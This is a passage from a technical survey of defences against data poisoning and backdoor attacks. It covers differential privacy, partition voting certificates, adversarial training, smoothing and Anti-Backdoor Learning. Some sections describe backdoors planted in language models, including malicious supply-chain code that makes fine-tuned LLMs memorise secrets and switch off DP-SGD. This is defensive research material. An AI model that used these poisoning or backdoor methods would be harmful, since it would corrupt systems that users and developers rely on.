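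To save computation, the researchers clipped the average gradient of each batch instead of each example's gradient, so the experiment did not test DP-SGD exactly. In the ten-example batch, the average gradient was 19.1, and clipping it to 1 moved w in the wrong direction, from 1 to 0.9. Clipping each example's gradient separately moved w to 1.08. The experiment's results are therefore good evidence about the drawbacks of adding noise but weaker evidence about clipping individual examples' gradients.

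### Private training of language models

In recent tests on language models, DP-SGD's protection similarly depended on the amount of poison. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, used DP-SGD to adapt the three-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B to judge whether film reviews were positive. The attacker planted a backdoor triggered by inserted text. DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor when 67 training records were poisoned, but only partly at 673 and not at 3,367. Even with ε_DP = 1, the theorem would guarantee practically nothing against 67 poisoned records, so the evidence for protection at that level is again only empirical.

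DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more when a model is learning a new skill. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) studies an attacker who tampers with a downloaded model's code so that further training makes the model memorise secrets from the user's data. The paper reports that DP-SGD with ε_DP = 4 reduced the attack's success to zero but removed over half of the improvement the training was meant to bring. The malicious code could also detect DP-SGD and switch it off.

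## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

DP-SGD lets every example influence the model and uses noise to blur that influence. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the method of Levine and Feizi, instead trains many models and lets each example influence only one of them. It works as follows:

1. Assign each example to one of, say, 50 parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by 50.
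2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. To classify a new input, run all the models and return the answer with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to parts in turn, a single insertion near the start would move all the later examples to different parts. Training must also be deterministic, so that a model whose part has not changed always votes the same way. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds. The models also must not use statistics from the whole dataset. The network design they borrowed rescaled images using constants computed from all the training data, so one poisoned example could have affected every model. Levine and Feizi instead computed the constants separately for each part.

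### The certificate

Inserting or deleting one example changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. A changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, because the winner can lose a vote and the runner-up can gain it. The prediction therefore cannot change if the lead is more than twice the number of insertions and deletions.

Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "dog", 12 vote "cat" and the other eight vote for other classes. The lead is 18, so nine changed votes can at worst produce a tie at 21 each, and ten can make "cat" win by 22 to 20. The certificate covers nine insertions or deletions if "dog" wins the tie by coming before "cat" in the fixed order, and eight otherwise.

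An altered image counts as two changes because the new pixels can give it a different hash, which moves it from one part of the data to another. This can change the votes of the models trained on those two parts. If the attacker changes only the label, a hash computed from the pixels stays the same, so the image remains in the same part and only one vote can change.

The defender can compute the certificate from the dataset as received. If the lead is 18 and "dog" wins ties, every dataset within nine changes of the received one gives the same answer. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made at most nine changes. The guarantee holds for any distribution of clean data and any kind of poison, whether crude, coordinated or correctly labelled. It also covers backdoors, in the sense that an image with a trigger gets the answer that models trained on the clean data would have given it,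 so a natural trigger that already fools those models, such as the tennis ball, still works.

### Accuracy on small parts

The certificate guarantees that poison did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The certificate is also useful only if the winning answer leads by many votes, which requires models trained on small parts of the data to agree most of the time. The defence therefore still assumes that a model can learn the task from a few clean examples.

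With 50 parts, no certificate can cover more than 25 changes. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves fewer examples for each model. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions against which at least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
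|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to recognise that a model trained on 20 images classifies about half correctly. Its mistakes are spread over the other nine digits, so the correct answer usually wins the vote. On CIFAR-10, the certificate covers nine changes among 50,000 training images, or 0.018%, and splitting the data into more parts weakens it. Accuracy is also only 70%, compared with about 92% for the networks trained on the whole dataset in the Witches' Brew experiments.

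These figures are calculated separately for each test image, assuming the attacker aims the entire budget at that image. An attacker who wants to change many predictions at once may need more poison.

Voting also limits the influence of small groups of clean examples. Five photos of a rare bird reach at most five of the 50 models, so the other 45 are trained without any photos of it and will probably outvote those five.

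### When the attacker can change only labels

If the images are trustworthy, every model can learn from all of them, using only the labels from its own part. Levine and Feizi first trained a network on the unlabelled images to extract features, then trained a simple classifier for each part on those features. With 1,000 parts of 50 labels each, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified at least half of the test images against 392 label flips. The corresponding figure for an earlier method, which smooths over randomly flipped labels, was 175.

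This depends heavily on the data. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi told the digits 1 and 7 apart by sorting the unlabelled images into two clusters and giving each "model" a single label, which served only to name the clusters. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correctly classified image was certified against 5,952 label flips out of 13,007 (45.8%). This works because the two clusters happen to match the two digits almost perfectly.

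Other data are much less suitable for voting. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, applied it to Cora-ML, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to assign each paper to one of seven topics. Splitting the labels into 80 parts left each model with about ten, and accuracy fell from 79% to about 40%. Splitting the citations into many parts left hardly any links in each, and the vote did worse than a model that ignores citations and so cannot be affected by attacks on them.

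The remedy is to create extra labels inside each part. Labels first spread along citations to neighbouring papers, and the model then adds its most confident predictions as further labels. This typically restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%. The certificate remains valid because each part is still processed separately, but the extra labels are accurate only if linked papers tend to share a topic.

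### Overlapping parts and random samples

DPA's proof assumes that every poisoned example switches a model's vote from the winner to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtains a better bound by training several models on each example. Suppose 100 models replace 50, each still trained on a fiftieth of the data, so that every example is used by exactly two. An inserted poisoned example can then cut the lead by four votes out of 100, the same proportion as two out of 50. But if one of its two models already votes for the runner-up, the attacker can gain only from the other, and the lead shrinks by at most two. The certificate is calculated by working out how much a poisoned example could cut the lead in each possible position and adding up the largest cuts.

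At the same accuracy, Finite Aggregation raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.1 percentage points on digits, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs. If each example is used to train d models, the defender must train d times as many models.

Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data. A poison may then reach several models or none, so the defender estimates how often each answer would win across all possible samples. Certificates based on these estimates have a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues report that bagging, with an error rate of 0.1%, certified fewer than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten poisons, while DPA certified more than 46% without this chance of error. The threat models differed slightly.

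Poison can reach slightly more models when the parts are kept separate than under random sampling. Levine and Feizi calculate that with 60,000 examples and 50 labels per model, 200 flipped labels reach at most 16.7% of the models with separate parts and 15.4% under random sampling. Bagging used only to improve accuracy usually gives each model a much larger sample. If each model gets half of the data, a single poisoned example reaches about half of the models.

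### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

DPA's weak results on CIFAR-10 might reflect a poor method or a hard problem. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes an answer. Let N be the size of the training set and, for a given test input, let n now be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner would probably get the answer right. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisons. If this is true, an attacker who knows the clean distribution and can insert and delete examples could reduce any learner to guessing with on the order of N/n poisons. For example, if classifying a photo takes 1,000 clean images, a defence trained on 50,000 images could tolerate at most on the order of 50 poisons.

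DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit. The defender can split the data into N/n parts of n examples, where n is just large enough to train a model that is usually right. The number of changes the certificate covers is then proportional to N/n. If the conjecture holds, a much stronger defence would require a learner that needs fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues prove this kind of scaling for some simple tasks. In one, the inputs fall into perfectly separated groups and the learner only has to discover each group's label. With 100 groups, it needs on the order of 100 examples, and an attacker can defeat it by changing on the order of 1% of the data. In another, the inputs have unrelated labels that the learner can only memorise, like the rare bird. The proofs exclude learners that always give a fixed answer, since poison cannot affect them.

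They also analyse bell-shaped clusters, one per class, and prove two general theorems about telling distributions apart. If two distributions have a total variation distance δ, telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing δN examples on average. These results support the conjecture less firmly, because they give only a lower bound on n, which can be much larger.

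For example, suppose 55% of the clean copies of a photo carry the label A and 45% carry B, and the learner must find the more common label. The alternative world has the percentages reversed, so δ is 10% and the theorem requires on the order of ten copies. The learner actually needs about 160 to be right 90% of the time. With 10,000 copies, N/n is therefore about 60. But A leads by about 1,000 copies, so counting the labels would usually still give the right answer after 800 copies labelled B were inserted. The gap between 60 and what counting can withstand widens as the labels become more evenly balanced, so the conjecture seems too pessimistic for noisy labels unless its constant can depend on the task.

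The conjecture also concerns attacks on one known input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that reasoning about each test input separately can overestimate the effect of indiscriminate attacks, because a single set of poisons may not work on all inputs at once.

Although not fully proven, the conjecture suggests that DPA can be strengthened by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained DPA's models on varied copies of each image, using existing recipes for distorting colours and shapes. On CIFAR-10, the models matched their earlier accuracy with half as many images, so the researchers could double the number of parts, which roughly doubled the number of changes that DPA could certify. On traffic signs, the number of certifiable changes more than tripled. DPA also became about as robust as a rival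 defence based on nearest neighbours once its models used the same hand-designed image features. Without those features, DPA had appeared far weaker than the rival at low accuracy.

### Counting the flips needed to capture a model

DPA's certificate assumes that one flipped label is enough to control a model's vote. This is plausible for a model trained on 20 examples but very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many flips it would take to change each model's vote to each class, then finds the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction.

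Suppose seven of ten models vote "dog" and three vote "cat", and "dog" wins ties. The attacker has to change three votes from "dog" to "cat". DPA assumes that one flip can change a model's vote, so it certifies two flips. If changing any of the seven votes takes at least 20 flips, the attacker needs at least 60, and EnsembleCert certifies 59.

The hard part is calculating how many label flips it takes to change each model's prediction. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the fact that training a neural network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to a simpler method that compares a new input with each training example. In one version with two classes and strong enough regularisation, each training example adds a fixed amount to a test image's score or subtracts it, depending on the example's label, and the sign of the total decides the class. If five examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 1 and −2,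 the total is 11. Flipping the first label lowers it to 1 and flipping the second lowers it to −7, so changing the class takes two flips. Flipping the largest contributions first is always the best attack. With more than two classes, the method computes close upper and lower bounds instead.

On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts using the same kind of model. On handwritten digits, it certified 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. In some tests, a single model trained on all the data did better still. On CIFAR-10, one such model was certified on some images against up to 1,000 flips, whereas DPA with 1,000 parts can never certify more than 500. Splitting the data may therefore waste robustness that the models already have.

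This advantage depends on how strongly the models are regularised. The results above used strong regularisation, which limits the effect of individual labels. With weak regularisation, adding parts improved the guarantee. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 ordinary linear classifiers had already certified 392 label flips on CIFAR-10, compared with the new method's 219.

The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its output differs from the infinite-width result by at most on the order of (ln w)/√w, with high probability, and this bound shrinks slowly as w grows. The CIFAR-10 network had one hidden layer and no non-linear step, and it worked on features extracted by another network. Gosch and colleagues add that making the calculation fast enough for image datasets reduces accuracy somewhat. The method also works only if the images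 are trustworthy, since altering one would change its similarity to the others.

### Large datasets

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photos, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They divided the width of every layer by the square root of the number of parts the data was split into, since computation grows with roughly the square of the width. Because each model was smaller and trained on only a fraction of the photos, training sixteen of them took 2.9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-sized model. Classifying 50,000 images, however, took 78 seconds instead of 14.

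The greater drawback was that accuracy fell from 52.5% for a single model to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each of the 16 models had only about 80 photos per class. With 16 parts, the certificate could cover at most eight changes among 1.28 million photos. Accuracy fell less, from 97% for the single model to 83% with 16 parts, when the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top 100 guesses.

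More data helps only if the task does not become harder. A dataset ten times as large can then support ten times as many parts of the same size, so the certificate covers about ten times as many poisons, but the same share of the data.

A language model generates text as a sequence of words or word fragments, called tokens, and each token affects those that follow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that ordinary voting certificates are poorly suited to text generation because they guarantee only that a classification stays the same. Its method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many examples an attacker would have to poison to make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

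### More poison than the certificate covers

The guarantee no longer holds once the attacker exceeds the certified number of poisons, but the attack may still fail. Wang and Feizi tested this with a backdoor attack on ImageNet. They put a black square on some training photos, labelled them all as one class and measured how often the square made the model predict that class. With the data split into 16 parts, no certificate could cover more than eight poisons, but the table shows that voting often helped against many more.

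| Trigger | Poisoned photos | Attack success, one model | Attack success, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Splitting the data reduces the number of poisons in each part, but not the average share of poison. With 32 poisons and 16 parts, each model trains on about two. It can memorise those two photos without learning that the square predicts the label. Wang and Feizi call this "poisoning overfitting" and treat it as a hidden assumption of the defence. If an attack depended only on the share of poison, voting would give no protection beyond the certificate.

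The comparison probably overstates the benefit of voting somewhat, because the 16 models had also learned much less about ordinary photos. The poison was also spread at random, whereas an attacker who can predict the hash could concentrate it in nine of the 16 parts, enough to control a majority, and give each of those models almost twice as many poisons. If the hash is a simple sum of pixel values, the attacker can choose the part by slightly changing one pixel. Wang and Feizi used a sum with random weights, which makes this harder. The certificate holds either way, because it assumes that every poison lands where it does the most damage.

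## Training against simulated or bounded perturbations

Voting limits how many models a poisoned example can affect. A defender can instead assume a limit on how much the attacker changes each example. The Witches' Brew attack, for example, changes each pixel value by at most 16 levels.

The defence comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to fool a finished model. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that do well on the worst version of every example:

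minimise over θ the average of max ℓ(θ; x′, y), where the maximum covers every x′ within r of x

Here x is the input, y its label, ℓ the loss and r the perturbation radius. For images, researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch.
2. Change each image slightly in the direction that raises its loss, and pull back any pixel value that has moved by more than r. Repeat this about ten times.
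3. Update the parameters using the altered images and their original labels.

Each repetition in step 2 needs another pass through the network, so training takes several times as long.

### A bound on the loss for clean data

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, explain why this also helps against poison. Suppose every training image is a clean image that the attacker has moved by at most r. Each clean original then lies within r of its poisoned version, so the worst loss within r of the poisoned version is at least the loss on the original. Averaging over all examples gives their theorem, which holds for any model:

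loss on clean data ≤ adversarial loss on poisoned data

The theorem measures the size of the attack by the ∞-Wasserstein distance. For two datasets of equal size, this is the largest gap between paired examples when the pairs are chosen to make that gap as small as possible. A pair with different labels counts as infinitely far apart, so the theorem applies only if the attacker leaves the labels intact. The attacker may alter any share of the images, including all of them.

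The bound is useful only if training achieves a low adversarial loss, and the attacker may be able to prevent that. It also limits only the average loss, so it does not rule out a targeted attack on one photo. In practice, step 2 finds only an approximate worst case, and a low loss on the training images does not guarantee a low loss on new ones.

A simple example from the same paper shows the effect of adversarial training. Each input has one strong feature, which averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 10,000 weak features, which average 0.01 and −0.01. All have a standard deviation of 1. The best model using all the features is right 92% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.02 in the training data can make it point towards the wrong class, and the best model for the poisoned data then gets only 50% on clean data. Adversarial training with r = 0.02 gives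 the weak features no weight, because a change of that size can reverse them, and the strong feature alone gives 84%.

Tao and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10 with r = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Six attacks cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 95% to between 9% and 61%. One of the most damaging added a fixed random pattern to all the images of each class, and the network learned the patterns instead of the objects. With adversarial training, accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% under all six attacks. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped. On unpoisoned data, adversarial training reached 85%, about nine percentage points below ordinary training. The researchers add that it can widen differences in accuracy between groups.

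### Choosing the radius and the distance

A defender rarely knows the attacker's radius. If the defender's radius r is too small, the clean originals may lie outside the region that training covers, and the theorem no longer applies. If r is too large, the bound becomes loose. In tests with a Euclidean attack radius of 0.5, the defender's best radius ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the attack. Larger values slightly reduced accuracy, while smaller ones left some of the damage in place.

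The distance measure can matter more. One dataset stacks a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photo, and either half alone identifies which of two classes the image belongs to. Ordinary networks learn only the digits, so randomising the digits cuts their accuracy to about 49%. Earlier researchers used adversarial training that let every pixel change by up to 0.3 of its range, and accuracy was still only 52%. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photo, which raised accuracy to 91%. They could do this because they knew which half was misleading.

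Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, exploited this dependence on the distance measure. They wanted to protect people's photos from unauthorised training, so the "attacker" here is the owner of the data. They changed one pixel in each image, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. The change is small in area but far larger than r at that pixel. The table compares this with error-minimising noise, an earlier method that changes every pixel by at most 8. Cutout, which blanks out a random square, and RandAugment, which applies random distortions, are standard ways of varying training images. The figures are percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

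| Training | Unaltered data | Small noise | One pixel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 19.6 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.9 | 36.3 | 79.7 | 33.9 |
| Adversarial, r = 8 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Adversarial and RandAugment | 85.5 | 85.1 | 44.9 | 46.2 |

Adversarial training completely removed the effect of the small noise but left the network no better than chance against the single pixel. Cutout and RandAugment did the reverse. No defence in the test worked well against both changes together.

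Convolution filters, which blend each pixel with its neighbours, also change images by more than the usual radius. *CUDA* (2023) used them to reduce the accuracy of adversarial training with r = 4 from 89.5% to 44.4%.

### Poison made for adversarial training

An attacker can also stay within the radius and design the poison to defeat this defence. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) found that error-minimising noise fails against adversarial training because it lowers the ordinary training loss but not the adversarial loss, so they designed noise to lower the adversarial loss. In tests reported in *CUDA*, this noise cut accuracy to 48.2%.

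Poisoning can also do damage that a defender would miss by checking only accuracy on ordinary images. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), the noise from Fu and colleagues did not reduce that accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on adversarial examples from 47.0% to 33.1%. The paper's own attack, which the same check would have missed, lowered it to 32.8%.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) proposed making poison from the features that adversarially trained models rely on, because the defence does not remove them. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, instead made the classes harder to tell apart. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), one version of their attack pushes each image's internal representation away from the centre of its own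 class, and another pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. With r = 8 for both attacker and defender, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13.3 percentage points, the same drop as discarding 83% of the training data would cause.

This result is consistent with Tao and colleagues' theorem. If images of different classes overlap, no model can achieve a low adversarial loss on them, so the bound allows a high loss on clean data too.

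### Backdoor triggers

The theorem does not cover backdoors, because the attacker also changes the test image. Whether adversarial training helps against them depends on the trigger. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) stamped a small checkerboard on some CIFAR-10 images. After adversarial training with r = 12, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, although ordinary accuracy had fallen to about 80%. Raising r to 16 stopped the attack but reduced accuracy to about 70%.

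Another version of adversarial training moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. This distorts small patches, and it cut the checkerboard trigger's success rate to nearly zero, with accuracy at about 85%. Moving pixels worked poorly against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but changing pixel values with r = 4 cut that attack's success rate from 98% to 5%. Since a defender does not know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two versions. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 97% to 2%, and accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from about 76% to 57%, and one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time.

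*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also reports a case in which adversarial training cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to at most 5%. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training did not lower this backdoor's success rate, although it made three types of network more robust to ordinary adversarial examples.

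### Simulating the attack during training

Ordinary adversarial training prepares the model for changes to the image it is classifying. A targeted attack changes some images in order to alter the output for another. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, therefore simulate this attack during training. With gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, each step works as follows:

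1. Draw a batch and split it at random, with about three quarters of the images acting as poisons and the rest as targets.
2. Give the targets a false label, the most common label among the poisons.
3. Adjust the poisons' pixels within r so that their gradient points in the same direction as the gradient the targets would give with the false label.
4. Put the two parts back together with all the original labels and update the model.

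If the poisoned images show dogs and a target image shows an otter, the poisoned images push the model towards labelling the otter a dog. The otter's correct label counteracts this in the same update. A real attacker may need 250 rounds of pixel adjustments on a substitute model, but the defender has the actual model and uses only five.

The researchers ran 20 trials of each attack on CIFAR-10. Where possible, the attacker knew about the defence and prepared the poison on a model trained with it. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials against undefended networks and in none against defended ones, though with only 20 trials, an attack with a true success rate of 10% could easily have failed every time. The defence lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours. Defences built around other attacks reduced MetaPoison's success rate from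 70% to 10%. They also reduced that of Poison Frogs, the attack that makes a parrot's representation match a dog's, from 100% to 15%. Training against gradient matching also gave substantial protection against other kinds of attack.

In one test, the defender retrained only the last layer and the attacker used Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target's internal representation with those of the poisons. Training against simulated poisons reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 10%, with 88.6% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training with r = 8 reduced it to 5%, but accuracy fell to 77.8%. Two filters stopped the attack completely and kept accuracy above 91%, though the researchers had supplied the exact number of poisons. When simulated poisons made up half of each training batch instead of three quarters, the attack succeeded 70% of the time.

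The defence also depends on how closely the simulated attack resembles the real one. For backdoors, Geiping and colleagues stamped a patch on 5% of the training images and trained with different simulated patches. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Simulated patch | Real patch: noisy checkerboard | Real patch: Firefox logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
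| Piece of another image | 25.8% | 25.6% |
| Optimised to do the most damage | 62.7% | 79.9% |

Training with noise patches helped much more against noise than against a logo. The optimised patches took six hours and gave little or no protection, probably because the worst patch is so hard to find.

### Augmentation and smoothing

Pasting in pieces of other images is the same as CutMix, a common augmentation method, which varies the training images to improve accuracy. Another such method, mixup, blends two whole images and their labels. Both add little computation to training. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) reports that CutMix greatly weakened backdoors and raised validation accuracy by 9%. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports that mixup helped when the attacker had patched part of the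 target class, but not when every image in the class carried the patch. Mixup was also weak against the one-pixel change, where accuracy reached only 33%.

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the whole training set and can certify predictions, but it requires many models. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained up to 1,000 models, each with fresh bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ, and took a vote. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes and the runner-up at most q, an attacker who adds a pattern to k training images cannot change the result while the pattern's Euclidean length is below σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/(2√k), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.2, p = 90% and q = 10%, the limit is 0.26 for one poisoned image and falls below 0.1 at seven. The tests used patterns of length 0.1, which, if pixel values run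 from 0 to 1, is enough to change one colour value by a tenth of its range, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by less than half a level out of 255. Even so, the method correctly classified and certified only about 24% of the CIFAR-10 images whose triggers had fooled an undefended model. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had also found this kind of noise of limited use. The certificate does not cover changed labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues smoothed over random label flips instead, but their certificates apply only to linear models.

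### Bounding every step of training

A defender can also calculate how far an attack could move the parameters. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this while training a single model. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each step, it works as follows:

1. Bound each example's gradient for every parameter setting between the current limits.
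2. Bound the gradient again, this time also allowing for any permitted change to the example.
3. For each parameter, assume that the attacker changes the k examples in the batch that would move it furthest.
4. Move the limits far enough to include every update this allows.

After training, the method certifies a prediction if every parameter setting within the final limits gives the same answer. It can analyse ordinary training if the attacker's changes are bounded. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip each gradient, because otherwise a single example could move the limits arbitrarily far.

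Suppose a batch has ten clean examples with x = 1 and y = 2, and the model predicts w·x. Training starts at w = 1 with a step size of 0.1 and clips gradients at 1, and the attacker can replace one example at each step. Nine gradients are −1 and the tenth can be anything from −1 to 1, so the first step takes w to between 1.08 and 1.1. After 20 steps, the calculated limits on w are 1.34 and 2.36, but an attacker who chose a new poison at every step could only move w to between 1.75 and 1.94. The calculated range is too wide because the method combines the lowest w with the gradient for the highest w, and this error grows with each step.

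In a large network, the method also assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real attack can achieve. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data. The guarantees were weaker for deep networks and for tasks with many classes. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the method never did better than Deep Partition Aggregation, and it beat label smoothing only when few labels were flipped. But it typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training, while Deep Partition Aggregation used 3,000 models.

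The method was more useful when most of the network was already fixed. The researchers retrained the last layers of a retinal scan classifier to recognise an additional condition, using batches of 6,000 images. Half of each batch showed that condition and might be poisoned. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original classifier until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch.

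*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to the removal of training examples and to differential privacy. It also calculates tighter limits with mixed-integer programming, a method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The paper suggests combining these limits with voting, which could show how much poison each model can withstand before its vote changes.

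## Separating poisoned examples by how they behave early in training

In a typical backdoor attack, every poisoned image carries the same trigger and the same false label. A network can fit all of them with one simple rule, such as "a checkerboard in the corner means dog". Recognising real dogs takes many features, so the network often learns the simple rule first.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured training loss on CIFAR-10 under nine backdoor attacks, each poisoning 10% of the training images. Under every attack, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. The loss on poisoned images fell faster under stronger attacks, and for six of the nine it was close to zero after two passes through the data.

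Li and colleagues found that discarding the lowest-loss examples after a few passes through the training data doesn't work. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 passes, many clean images have a low loss too. By then the model has also learned the backdoor, so the defender has to remove it as well as find the poisoned images.

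### Isolating a few poisons and unlearning them

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) first widens the gap in loss, then uses a small number of isolated poisons to undo the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. For the first 20 passes, lower the loss of every example that is above a threshold τ and raise the loss of every example below it.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 passes to recover accuracy.
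4. For the last 20 passes, raise the loss on the isolated examples while lowering it on the rest.

With ℓ as an example's loss, step 1 minimises the average of

sign(ℓ − τ) · ℓ

and step 4 minimises

(average ℓ over the remaining examples) − (average ℓ over the isolated examples)

Li and colleagues set the loss threshold τ to 0.5. With the usual classification loss, this corresponds to giving the labelled class a probability of about 61%. The loss on clean examples stays around τ, while the loss on poisoned examples quickly falls below it. In a test with a simple grid pattern as the trigger, 100% of the isolated images were poisoned, compared with 26% without the threshold.

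With 5,000 poisons among 50,000 images, step 2 isolates 500 and leaves 4,500 in the training data. Step 4 can still work because it compares the average over the remaining examples, of which only 9% are poisoned, with the average over the isolated ones, which are all poisoned. If all the poisons have similar gradients, the push away from the backdoor is about 11 times as strong as the pull towards it. Deleting the same 500 images and retraining from scratch left the attack success rate at 100%.

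Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut their average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. It still worked fairly well when half the dataset was poisoned, with success rates of 5% to 27% for four attacks. At 70% poison, two of those four attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time.

ABL was weaker against triggers spread across the whole picture. A faint pattern blended into traffic-sign images still worked 25% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that such triggers resemble patterns in clean images, which makes them harder to isolate, like the hats and tennis balls discussed earlier.

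If the dataset contains no poison, ABL isolates 500 easy clean images and makes the model unlearn them. Li and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, measured a fall from 91.2% to 70.4% with the same type of network. The reason for the difference is unclear. A defender who doesn't know whether there has been an attack would find a 21-point loss hard to accept.

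Later methods try to isolate poisoned examples more accurately. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes one that keeps adjusting the split between clean and poisoned examples, and another that gradually reduces the number of clean examples isolated by mistake.

### Learning features before labels

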